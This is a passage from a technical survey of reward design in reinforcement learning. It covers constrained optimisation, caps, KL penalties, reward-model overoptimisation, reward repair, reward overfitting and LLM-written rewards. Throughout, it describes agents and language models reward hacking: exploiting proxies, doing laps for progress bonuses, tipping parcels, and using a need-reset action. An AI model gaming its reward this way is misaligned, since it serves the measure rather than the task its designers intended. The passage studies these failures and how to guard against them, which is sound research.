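$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected cost and $d$ the limit. If a trip's cost is 1 when it includes a collision and 0 otherwise, $J_C$ is the share of trips with a collision, and the owner's limit is $d = 0.01$. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses 0-or-1 costs like this one so that designers can state every limit as a rate.

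The usual way to solve the problem is to train on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, where $\lambda$ is a penalty called a Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm compares the measured cost $\hat{J}_C$ with the limit and adjusts the penalty:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$$

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare this adjustable penalty to a thermostat. The penalty rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls once it complies. The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast the penalty changes.

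Suppose a trolley blocks the shortcut on 6 of every 100 trips. On those trips, the shortcut returns 7.5 and the detour 3 before any collision penalty, so hitting the trolley gives a higher return than the detour until $\lambda$ reaches 4.5. The designer drops the fixed penalty, starts $\lambda$ at 0 and sets $\alpha$ to 100.

| Batch of 100 trips | Trips with a collision | Update | New $\lambda$ |
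|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0 + 100 × (0.06 − 0.01) | 5 |
| Second | 2 | 5 + 100 × (0.02 − 0.01) | 6 |
| Third | 0 | 6 + 100 × (0 − 0.01) | 5 |

The updates have brought $\lambda$ close to the penalty that the designer once chose by hand, but they continue. Another batch without collisions lowers $\lambda$ to 4, and the robot again gets more reward by clipping the trolley than by avoiding it. In the long run $\lambda$ hovers around 4.5 and the robot collides once per hundred trips, the most the constraint allows.

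The limit applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out any particular collision. It counts brushing a trolley the same as injuring a person, unless the designer sets a separate limit for collisions with people. The limit also takes effect late, since the robot had to collide six times before it received any penalty.

Rare events are hard to measure, too. If a robot's true collision rate is 3% of trips, about a fifth of all batches of 100 trips will contain one collision or none, and the algorithm will then leave the penalty unchanged or lower it. Some limits are also impossible to meet. If people walk into the moving robot on 2% of trips whatever it does, $\lambda$ rises by 1 on average after every batch. A direct delivery returns 6 and standing still returns −20, so after about 1,300 batches the robot does better by never setting off.

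### Setting a limit or tuning a penalty

Work on legged robots gives the most direct comparison between limits and penalties. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, trained a simulated 60-kilogram quadruped to walk forward without rolling or pitching by more than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Their method, ROGER, has no multiplier that needs several updates to catch up. It sets the weights directly from how close each tilt is to its limit:

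$$\Delta = \min\Big(\sum_j (\tilde{R}_j/\tau_j)^2,\; 1\Big), \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \Delta$$

where $\tilde{R}_j$ is an estimate of tilt $j$, $\tau_j$ is its limit and $\lambda_0$ is the weight on speed. The penalties share the remaining weight, $\Delta$, and the larger tilt gets more of it. If roll is at half its limit and pitch is zero, speed keeps 75% of the weight. At nine-tenths of the limit it keeps 19%, and at the limit the robot trains only on reducing its tilt.

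ROGER kept violations near zero throughout training and earned up to 50% more of the speed reward than comparable methods. A physical quadruped trained with it learned to walk within an hour and never fell. One ordinary fixed penalty also kept the simulated robot within its limits, but the researchers had to search over a grid of values to find it. The main benefit of setting a limit was therefore avoiding that search. A designer can determine a maximum tilt from the hardware, but a penalty weight has no physical meaning to base the choice on.

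Other constrained methods have protected robots less well during training. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite reports of about 1,300, 960 and 300 violations per 1,000 attempts for three such methods on quadrupeds, and suggest that multipliers that adjust slowly are one cause. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes a more favourable quadruped benchmark, in which separating constraints from rewards simplified training and helped policies transfer from simulation to real robots. It calls constrained training on humanoid hardware an open challenge, and addresses it by setting separate smoothness limits for upper-body and lower-body joints.

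Constraints succeeded on a driving benchmark where tuned weights failed. Girgis and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to plan short drives on NAVSIM-v2, with a main reward for progress, comfort and lane keeping. Three constraints required the model to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and respect the direction of traffic, each 99% of the time. The benchmark multiplies the scores for such rules, so breaking any one makes the overall score zero.

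| Training | Overall score | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.490 | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.954 |
| Weighted sum, tuned weights | 0.623 | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| Overall score as the reward | 0.612 | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| Constraints | 0.774 | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 |

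The models trained on the two weighted sums made more progress by leaving the road more often than the original model did, even though the tuned sum put 80% of its weight on staying on the road. Training on the overall score did no better, probably because one broken rule reduced the whole reward to zero, as with a strict gate. The constrained model gave up some progress but stayed on the road. It still missed all three of its 99% targets on these test scenes, though it reached 98.9% on following the direction of traffic. In a second set of harder, artificial scenes, it avoided at-fault collisions only 85.3% of the time. At best, the algorithm enforces a limit only on the training data, so the designer has to measure compliance again wherever the policy will be used.

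### Constrained rewards in language-model training

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, so it can cancel a small multiplier just as it can cancel a small fixed weight. Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise the reward and each cost separately, then apply the multipliers. This raised the overall score on the driving test from 0.743 to 0.774. *Faithful GRPO* (2026), which applies constraints to visual reasoning, adds that separate standardisation isn't enough. With fixed multipliers, training settles on one compromise between the terms and is not forced to meet a threshold.

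On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Girgis and colleagues made brevity the main reward and correctness a constraint. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of problems correctly, using 257 tokens on average. The same model trained on a weighted sum of separately standardised rewards answered 76.8% correctly, using 127 tokens.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported a much worse result from adapting an earlier constrained method for language models to their own experiments. The method collapsed in all four maths settings. With the reward for short answers, the two Qwen3 models solved 14.0% and 22.2% of new problems in four attempts, compared with 48.1% and 63.4% after training on correctness alone. With the reward for negative answers, they solved 3.5% and 4.0%. These results were almost the same as those for the plain sum, which has no constraint.

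The order of operations probably explains part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues' constrained rule combined the rewards into one number and then used standard GRPO. On hard problems, most groups contain no correct answer, so raising the multiplier on correctness has no effect in those groups, while the brevity reward keeps its full effect. When Girgis and colleagues deliberately combined the rewards first, accuracy at 7 billion parameters fell to 73.1% but did not collapse, so the difficulty of the problems must matter as well. A constraint on correctness will probably help little while the model is nearly always wrong.

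### Caps and clipping

A cap limits how much a term can pay, which stops the agent from collecting so much of it that nothing else matters. The delivery robot once had a bonus of 0.5 for every metre gained and no charge for metres lost, and it earned more by doing laps than by going straight to the door. An honest trip of 40 metres earns 20 in progress, so the designer caps progress at 20 per trip:

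| Behaviour | Uncapped bonus | Bonus capped at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver in 40 seconds | 26 | 26 |
| Eight laps, then deliver at 200 seconds | 50 | 10 |
| Ten laps and no delivery | 30 | 0 |

With the cap, direct delivery is the best option. But the designer must know how much bonus a genuine attempt can earn to set the cap, and a cap of 20 would be too low for a door 60 metres away. The cap also fixes only part of the fault, because a robot that can't deliver still earns more by pacing the loop for four laps than by standing still. Once the robot has earned the full 20, the bonus no longer guides it to the door.

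Bohlinger and Peters use a reward term with a built-in maximum. Their walking robots receive $2e^{-\epsilon^2/0.25}$ for matching a commanded speed, where $\epsilon$ is the error in metres per second, so the reward peaks at 2 when tracking is perfect. But the signal is weak far from the target. The reward is 0.74 at an error of 0.5 metres per second, 0.04 at 1 and practically zero at 2.

Auxiliary terms can together outweigh the main reward even when each term is capped separately. In Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment, accuracy, format and length could each add at most 1 to the reward, and format and length together still outweighed accuracy. Capping all the auxiliary terms at a joint total of half the main reward would be safer, but an agent that succeeds only 30% of the time would still get more reward by ignoring the task and collecting the auxiliary rewards.

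A floor sets a minimum reward. Bohlinger and Peters set theirs at zero to keep clumsy robots from falling over early, but this also gives every step that would have scored below zero the same reward. If the tracking reward is 1, a step with penalties of 1.5 and one with penalties of 6 both get a total of zero, so the robot doesn't learn that the second was worse.

The floor can also favor one violent movement over several mild ones. Suppose tracking earns a reward of 2 on each of four steps, and the penalties total 4. If the penalties are spread evenly, each step earns 1, for a total of 4. If they all fall on one step, that step earns zero instead of −2 and the other three earn 2 each, for a total of 6. A designer can check whether this matters by logging the total before clipping and the share of steps that reach the floor. Penalties for anything dangerous should be applied after clipping,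 so that the floor can't reduce them.

### Staying close to a known policy

Constraints and caps protect against failures that the designer has thought of. A distance penalty is meant to protect against the others, by discouraging the agent from moving far from a reference policy whose behaviour is already acceptable. For language models, this is usually the model before reinforcement learning:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

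The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average log ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy $\pi_0$'s probability, taken over answers sampled from the new policy. The best policy for this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of the hack under the best policy are then $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times its odds under the reference model. If the reference model would produce the hack once in a million answers, the best policy produces it about 2% of the time. If the reference model would produce it once in a thousand, the best policy produces it about 96% of the time. The penalty therefore mainly blocks behaviour that was already extremely rare, and it suppresses a brilliant new solution as much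 as a new hack. Beigi and colleagues note that such penalties often reduce performance for this reason.

The classic measurement of the danger is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for the truth, trained smaller proxies on its judgments and then optimised against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising while the true score rose, peaked and fell. When they simply picked the best of several answers according to the proxy, the true score followed

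$$R_{\text{true}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The peak is at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. A designer could stop at the peak, but finding it requires some measurements of the true score.

Laidlaw and colleagues asked in 2025 what a designer can guarantee without such measurements. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ over the situations that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ in any way at all. The farther a policy departs from those situations, the less the correlation promises. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharp form of this trade-off. With both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and $P$ for the gain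 in the proxy,

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; rP - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

The distance $\chi^2$ compares how often the two policies take each action in each state. With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 at a distance of 1.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.38. The same proxy gain at a distance of 5 guarantees only that the true reward falls by at most 0.4. If the new policy does anything that the reference policy never does, there is no guarantee.

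Liu, Sun and Zheng train a policy to maximise this lower bound, which means optimising against the worst reward function consistent with the correlation. In five test environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method and were competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case returns are partly to be expected, since the policies were trained to maximise worst-case return.

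The method also requires a value for $r$, and the researchers say there is no principled way to choose one. They searched for values and chose 0.3 for traffic control and 0.9 for insulin dosing. Even a correct value applies only in familiar situations, which is why Pan and colleagues could measure strongly positive correlations under policies that were already hacking the reward.

Measurement errors weaken this safeguard too. A second network has to estimate the distance, and Liu, Sun and Zheng found that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained theirs too little, so the policies visited situations that the reference policy never had. Training the network more thoroughly made such visits much rarer.

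The effect of a distance penalty also depends on the quality of the reference. Bohlinger and Peters searched for better robot bodies using a frozen network that predicts returns, starting from ten randomly altered versions of each robot. A penalty kept the search near the manufacturer's design or a similar well-engineered one. The table gives the average change in actual return.

| Robot | No distance penalty | With the penalty | Penalty alone, ignoring predictions |
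|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 quadruped | −18.9 | 20.6 | 19.6 |
| MIT Humanoid | 2.2 | 28.8 | 28.0 |
| Golem hexapod | 0.5 | 16.9 | 16.4 |

Without the penalty, the search found bodies that the network rated highly but that walked badly. Adding the penalty produced good results, but the last column shows that almost all of the gain came from moving back toward a good design. The same penalty helps much less when the designer's reference is poor.

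### When the reward itself is uncertain

The designer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. The designer then rewards the agent with the lowest score, or with the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If three models give a strange answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, using the lowest score gives the agent 0.2 instead of the average of 0.63, so it has little reason to repeat the answer.

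This works only if the models make different mistakes. If the people who supplied the training data tended to prefer long answers, all three models may give long nonsense a score of 0.9. Li and colleagues report that earlier work found ensembles reduce hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members share systematic errors. In Liu, Sun and Zheng's language-model test, an ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy. Running several reward models also takes a lot of compute for large language models.

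Disagreement between predictions can still be a useful warning sign. Bohlinger and Peters' network made three predictions for each robot body. As the researchers pushed designs further in the direction the search had chosen, the predictions began to diverge clearly before actual performance collapsed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design in 2017. As Girgis and colleagues describe it, the method treats the reward the designer wrote as a single observation of what the designer wanted and infers a probability for each possible true reward. If the delivery robot's designer tested it in a building without stairs, a reward that ignores stairs and one that penalises them heavily would have produced the same good behaviour, so both remain plausible. A cautious robot would therefore avoid stairs in a new building.

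The inference cannot account for features missing from the designer's list of possibilities. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection to a later version that asks the designer to choose between reward functions, since the designer must know every component and understand its effects. In the paper's method, people watch the agent's best attempts and mark the parts they dislike. One test reward gave 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for each step forward but had no penalty for turning, so the agent kept turning on the spot. Simulated feedback against four turns in a row supplied the missing penalty.

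Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill use comparisons instead in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They keep the hand-written reward and learn a correction to it:

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and pair its attempts with attempts by a reference policy. A judge picks the better attempt in each pair, and a neural network adjusts $g$ to fit these judgments. Training favors leaving the reward unchanged where it already ranks a pair correctly, and lowering the reward of the worse attempt where it doesn't. Suppose the delivery robot earns 9.5 for tipping its parcel out and 6 for a proper delivery. A correction of −7 for tipping lowers that reward to 2.5 and leaves the reward for a proper delivery at 6.

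They tested this on four environments known for reward hacking, with three runs each. Policies trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy in every environment. After only two corrections, the method beat every alternative in three environments and tied with the best one in traffic control. Its final results matched or beat those of all the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch and penalising distance from the reference policy, even when the reference policy was random.

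The judge in these tests was a simulation that knew the true reward. A real judge would have to compare entire attempts, which run to 5,760 steps in the insulin environment. The repaired reward also still had a fault in that environment, where performance eventually fell when the researchers kept training on it.

### Safeguards can be wrong too

All of these safeguards depend on something a designer has specified, so one could object that they only move the problem of specification. A robot with bumper sensors only on its front could meet its collision limit by reversing into people. A subtler case is *IR³*, in which Beigi and colleagues reconstruct the reward that a trained language model seems to be following, split it into features and identify those that are unusually active in known examples of hacking. One of their remedies caps those features' contribution, typically at 10% to 20%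 of the original level. In their tests, the features detected hacked answers with more than 90% precision. But a hack unlike any of the known examples may involve other features, which the cap would not limit.

A safeguard can be useful even though, as the objection says, none is complete. It can be much easier to specify than the whole goal. The owner who can't say how many seconds a collision is worth can still say that collisions are tolerable on at most one trip in a hundred. Safeguards can also fail in different situations from the reward. A limit on failed deliveries won't stop the robot from tipping parcels onto the floor if it relies on the same tray scale as the reward, but a person comparing videos of two trips would notice the parcel on the floor. That person would miss failed deliveries by a robot that had learned to block the camera, but a count of complaints from recipients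 would pick them up.

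## What complexity costs when it comes too early

Each addition described so far gives the designer something else to tune, such as a weight, a switching time, a threshold or a limit. It also gives the agent more ways to earn reward without succeeding and makes failures harder to trace. If a simpler reward would have trained a good policy, the addition brings no benefit and can make the policy worse. The finished reward may also suit only the learning algorithm used to tune it.

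### The arithmetic of an extra term

Only the ratios between weights matter, so a designer with $n$ terms can fix one weight and search over the rest. Trying $v$ values of each in every combination, with $s$ training runs per combination to average out luck, takes

$$s \cdot v^{\,n-1}$$

runs. The table assumes five values per weight, three runs per combination and 15 minutes per run, the time in which Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk.

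| Terms | Combinations | Training runs | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 19 hours |
| 4 | 125 | 375 | 4 days |
| 5 | 625 | 1,875 | 20 days |
| 7 | 15,625 | 46,875 | 16 months |
| 10 | 1,953,125 | 5,859,375 | 167 years |

The delivery robot's three terms are manageable, but each further term multiplies the number of settings to test by five. Tuning one weight at a time requires far fewer settings, 45 for ten terms, but it can miss the best combination when the right value of one weight depends on the others.

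The right weights can also depend on the learning algorithm's settings. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, tested this on a simulated lunar lander. For each pairing of one reward weight with one algorithm setting, they tried 100 values of each and trained ten times per combination, or 100,000 runs per pairing. The best weight for distance to the landing pad varied widely with the algorithm's settings. The best weight for tilting hardly varied and was mostly near zero, although its default was 100, so training could apparently have done without that term.

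Extra terms can also increase the reward an agent gets for failing. In Li and colleagues' toy model, an auxiliary reward is safe for a learner that follows the average reward only if its weight is below the main weight times the agent's success rate. If an agent can collect several auxiliary rewards by neglecting the task, this limit applies to their sum. With a main reward of 1 and auxiliary rewards of 0.1 each, one auxiliary reward on its own is safe once the agent succeeds more than 10% of the time, but five together are safe only above 50%.

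When such a reward fails, the designer has more possible causes to check. Three terms form three pairs that might conflict, and 20 terms form 190. Iwata and colleagues could test all eight combinations of three guiding terms for their swinging robot, but 20 terms have over a million combinations. Removing one term at a time needs only 20 comparisons, but it misleads when two terms have the same effect. If both penalise jerky movement, removing either changes little, and the designer may wrongly conclude that neither is needed.

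### A reward fitted to one learner

Designers who tune a reward by trial and error usually use one algorithm and one set of settings. The reward may work badly with other algorithms or settings. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

In their definition, a learning context is an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Let $F_D(R)$ be the average task-metric score of policies trained on reward $R$ across a set of contexts $D$. Reward $R_1$ is overfit to a smaller set $D_1$ if some other reward $R_2$ exists for which

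$$F_{D_1}(R_1) > F_{D_1}(R_2) \quad \text{and} \quad F_D(R_1) < F_D(R_2)$$

So $R_1$ wins in the contexts where the designer tested it and loses over the wider range.

They looked for overfitting in Hungry Thirsty, a version of the food-and-water grid that Singh and colleagues had used. Each attempt lasts 200 steps, and walls block some moves. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

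A reward function here is four numbers, written $[a, b, c, d]$, one for each state of the agent's body:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | $a$ | $b$ |
| Not hungry | $c$ | $d$ |

The task metric is $[0, 0, 1, 1]$. Booth and colleagues drew each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded combinations that clearly favoured drinking forever, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple standard algorithm, and ranked the reward functions by the task metric. Then they changed one setting and ranked them again.

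They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that keep the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

| Settings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
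| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 55.5% |

If one reward did better than another at one setting, it was thus barely more likely than chance to do better at a different setting. The reward $[-1, -1, -1, 0.1]$ was among the most extreme cases. Over 1,000 further runs, its agents averaged somewhere between 87,000 and 102,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99.

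Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 107 hand-written rewards with Q-learning and with three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). PPO and A2C agreed somewhat, with a tau of 0.25, and the other five pairs ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, though smaller, as expected for a case picked because it was extreme.

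These correlations probably overstate the problem. Changing the discount factor changes the objective as well as the learner, which is why the delivery robot came to prefer the shortcut. But the rankings also hardly agreed when the learning rate changed, which doesn't affect the objective. Many of the 5,196 rewards may also have performed about equally badly, in which case their order was partly luck. And the scores covered the whole of training, so a reward that slowly produced the right policy could rank below one that quickly produced a mediocre policy.

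The best rewards were often simple. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task metric. For Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99, the best of the 5,196 was $[-0.05, -0.05, 0.5, 0.5]$, which depends only on hunger. With a discount factor of 0.5, the best was $[-1, -1, 0, 1]$, which also depends on thirst.

### Thirty experts on a small grid

Booth and colleagues then gave the same task to 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. The first 12 used a six-by-six grid and struggled, so the other 18 got a four-by-four grid.

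The researchers called a reward valid if its best policy also achieved the highest possible score on the task metric, wherever the food and water were. They computed the best policy directly, so the result didn't depend on how well an agent learned. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With them in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the experts had written a reward that failed to encode the task.

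The often-quoted figure that 68% of experts overfitted their reward refers to 15 of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout. The test was also looser than the formal definition. The researchers retrained all of each person's rewards with PPO, A2C and DDQN, regardless of which algorithm that person had used. They counted a reward as overfit if an earlier attempt beat it by 20,000 steps without hunger (2% of the million steps in a training run) under any of the three algorithms. People who had tried more rewards therefore had more chances to be counted. Some differences were far above the threshold, however. One participant tried $[-0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 1]$, which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and then submitted $[-5, 15, 5, 100]$, which scored 1,031.

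Almost all the experts (97%) added to the task metric, even though every available algorithm could learn from that metric alone. They tried an average of 4.1 different rewards.

### Judging steps when the agent adds them up

Most of the invalid rewards seem to have come from the mistake of scoring each state by how good it was in itself, which 83% of the 30 experts did at some point. Being hungry but not thirsty is better than being both, so they gave it a higher reward, often a positive one. But the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over 200 steps, and it can collect a modest reward repeatedly.

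Participant P23 submitted $[-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]$, which ranks the states sensibly. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns up to 0.5 a step. An agent that goes for food and turns back whenever it gets thirsty averages roughly 0.6 a step if the food is three steps away, so eating is worthwhile. If the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the small grid, the agent gets thirsty before arriving on about 61% of trips and averages roughly 0.4, so the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry.

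The gap between the rewards for standing at the water and for eating is too small for the length of the walk. It doesn't matter that 0.5 is positive, because subtracting 0.5 from all four values would lower every 200-step return by exactly 100 and leave the best policy unchanged. Lowering only the second value, to 0, makes the trip worthwhile at both distances.

P23 had even warned of this during the session, saying that an agent would accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food. Only 30% of the experts made a similar comment. Knowing that rewards add up is not enough, because the designer also has to calculate the totals.

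One way to avoid the error is to compare whole attempts. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) uses Kendall's tau to score how well a reward's ranking of attempts matches a person's. In its driving example, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it scores higher than a parked car. Few people would guess this from the three numbers. In a test with 11 practitioners choosing between rewards for Hungry Thirsty, the score raised the rate at which they picked rewards that trained good policies by 41%.

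People without training in AI also tend to specify too much. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, asked 15 of them to write rewards that would reproduce behaviour shown in a video. In the main test, 47% of the rewards were correct, but about three-quarters of the correct ones gave values to more items than necessary. The tasks were small and had no chance events, and an agent could not get stuck in a loop. This ruled out the mistake many of the experts made, so the two success rates aren't comparable.

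### How far a small grid generalises

Hungry Thirsty has an exact task metric, tiny maps and a reward of four numbers. The validity failures probably also occur in larger tasks, because the reasoning error that causes them doesn't depend on the size of the grid, and someone designing a reward for a real robot can't compute the best policy to check for it. The near-zero correlations are less likely to have the same values in larger tasks. Dierkes and colleagues found that one of the lander's weights depended strongly on the algorithm's settings and another hardly at all. Seo and colleagues used nearly the same short reward for two humanoids and three algorithms. These results suggest that overfitting is a risk to test for and that some reward terms are more prone to it than others.

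### Language models that write rewards

Most of the experts spent their hour revising rewards by hand, and language models can now do that work. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the system that wrote the rewards for the button-pressing robot arm. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4 used a task description and the simulator's source code to write 16 candidate rewards in each of five rounds. In later rounds, it revised the best earlier candidate, using training figures for each term of the reward. Ma and colleagues repeated this search five times for each task.

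In one example, the system added complexity in stages to a reward for turning an object in a robot hand. The first version had two terms, one for rotation and one for the fingers' distance from the object. The revision sharpened the rotation term, changed the distance formula and added a penalty for spinning too fast.

Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which should have favoured them. But Eureka chose its rewards by training with those same settings, so the comparison doesn't show how its rewards would do with another algorithm. When Eureka was not given separate figures for each reward term, its average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%, which suggests that a breakdown by term helps automated designers as well as human ones.

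Eureka's feedback is numerical, so it can miss a policy that reaches the goal in the wrong way. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) added a model that evaluates videos. The system, RDA, splits an instruction into subtasks and writes a reward term for each. After training, the video model scores each subtask and describes what went wrong, and the next round revises both the subtasks and the code. In one task, a humanoid told to push a package with its hands leaned on it with its torso instead, so RDA added a gate that made the reward for forward motion depend on contact from both hands. The policy was already moving the package to its goal before this change, and its score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 afterward. Another language model gave those scores, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

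### What the BIRD benchmark tested

In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared iterative reward design systems on a common benchmark called BIRD. In most of its searches, a language model wrote eight rewards in each of five rounds, so each of these searches trained 40 policies. Of 30 refinements, four clearly helped: keeping the training checkpoint with the highest return under its own reward, summarising the feedback, using task success to score candidates, and showing the model its last four turns.

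None of the 30 varied the number of terms in the reward, so they say nothing direct about whether short rewards beat long ones.

The later rounds, which mostly tuned coefficients, brought the rewards no closer to the hand-written reference rewards that came with the tasks. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance to the reference shrank significantly in one and grew in ten. Closeness to the reference was almost uncorrelated with the final score. The search was therefore finding rewards that trained better policies in this setup. That is the goal of reward design, but the rewards may also have been overfitted to the setup, and only training with other algorithms could show whether they were.

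High scores did not guarantee sensible behaviour. Of 67 policies for humanoid walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and both had co-written the paper. But the reference reward was clearly flawed, since two scripted policies, one hopping backwards and one rocking on the spot, earned about as much. In a simulated care task, a high-scoring itch-scratching policy at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

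Across all benchmarks, 11 of the 75 clips rated highest for task completion were rated very low for naturalness. The problem was concentrated in the humanoid tasks.

### Whether cheap search weakens the case for starting simple

Automated search removes much of the work of tuning reward weights. Dierkes and colleagues searched over three to seven reward weights and several algorithm settings together, using as much computing time as 80 to 133 full training runs. A grid search over seven weights alone, with five values for each, would need 78,125 runs. The joint search usually matched or beat searching for either weights or settings alone, and took about as long. A designer with a fast simulator therefore has less reason to avoid a fifth or sixth term just because it adds a weight to tune.

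However, a search for a reward is only as good as its measure of success, and it tests only the situations it includes. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for a reward with 12 adjustable numbers to supplement the task reward in small grid puzzles. This extra reward was for satisfying four artificial needs: seeing something new, picking an object up, dropping one, and operating a door or box. The search and the checks on its top candidates took 1,560 training runs.

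The more sophisticated of two search methods chose a reward that helped on a puzzle the search had not used. Metoyer then retrained agents with one new action that had not been part of the search. The action reset all four needs to zero, which gave the agent the full reward for all of them at once. With this action available, the success rate on a door-unlocking puzzle, averaged over training, fell from 82.9% to 13.6%, below the rate with the task reward alone.

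Search scores can also overstate how well a candidate performs. That method's three finalists scored 0.68 to 0.71 during the search but 0.50 to 0.60 on fresh runs. Metoyer suggests that the search had picked lucky results, a common problem when choosing the best of many noisy scores. But the three finalists from a purely random search improved on fresh runs, so luck may not be the whole explanation. On those runs, the best random-search candidate scored slightly higher than the method's best.

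Automated search also takes considerable computing time, even if it is less demanding than the alternatives. Lee and colleagues list as a limitation that their system needs a full training run for every candidate, and BIRD's humanoid searches took about 24 hours each on a high-end graphics processor. Few designers could run 40 candidates on a physical robot. Even in simulation, someone has to look at what the winning policy does, and odd behaviour is harder to explain when the reward has many terms, whether a person or a program wrote it. Automated search is therefore a good reason to try more weights, but a weaker reason to start with more terms.

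### The cost of too little structure

Starting simple can also waste a lot of training. Lee and colleagues trained policies on a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and compared them with policies trained on the benchmarks' hand-written dense rewards and on automated ones:

| Reward | Success on 12 tabletop tasks | Success on 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 17% | 0% |
| Hand-written, dense | 74% | Under 10% |
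| Eureka | 87% | 52% |
| RDA | 90% | 42% |

On the humanoid tasks, a designer using only the success reward would have learned almost nothing, because a success rate of zero doesn't show which part of the task is too hard. Adding terms didn't guarantee better results, since the hand-written rewards did nearly as badly. RDA also struggled on a basketball task, where its reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from exploring throws.

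Task knowledge made a large difference in Metoyer's experiments as well. Agents with the searched reward solved the new puzzle in 4 of 20 runs, while agents with an older reward that gave credit specifically for picking up keys and opening the locked door solved it in all 20. Verma's search agent collapsed when trained on correctness alone, which is further evidence that the shortest reward isn't always the safest.

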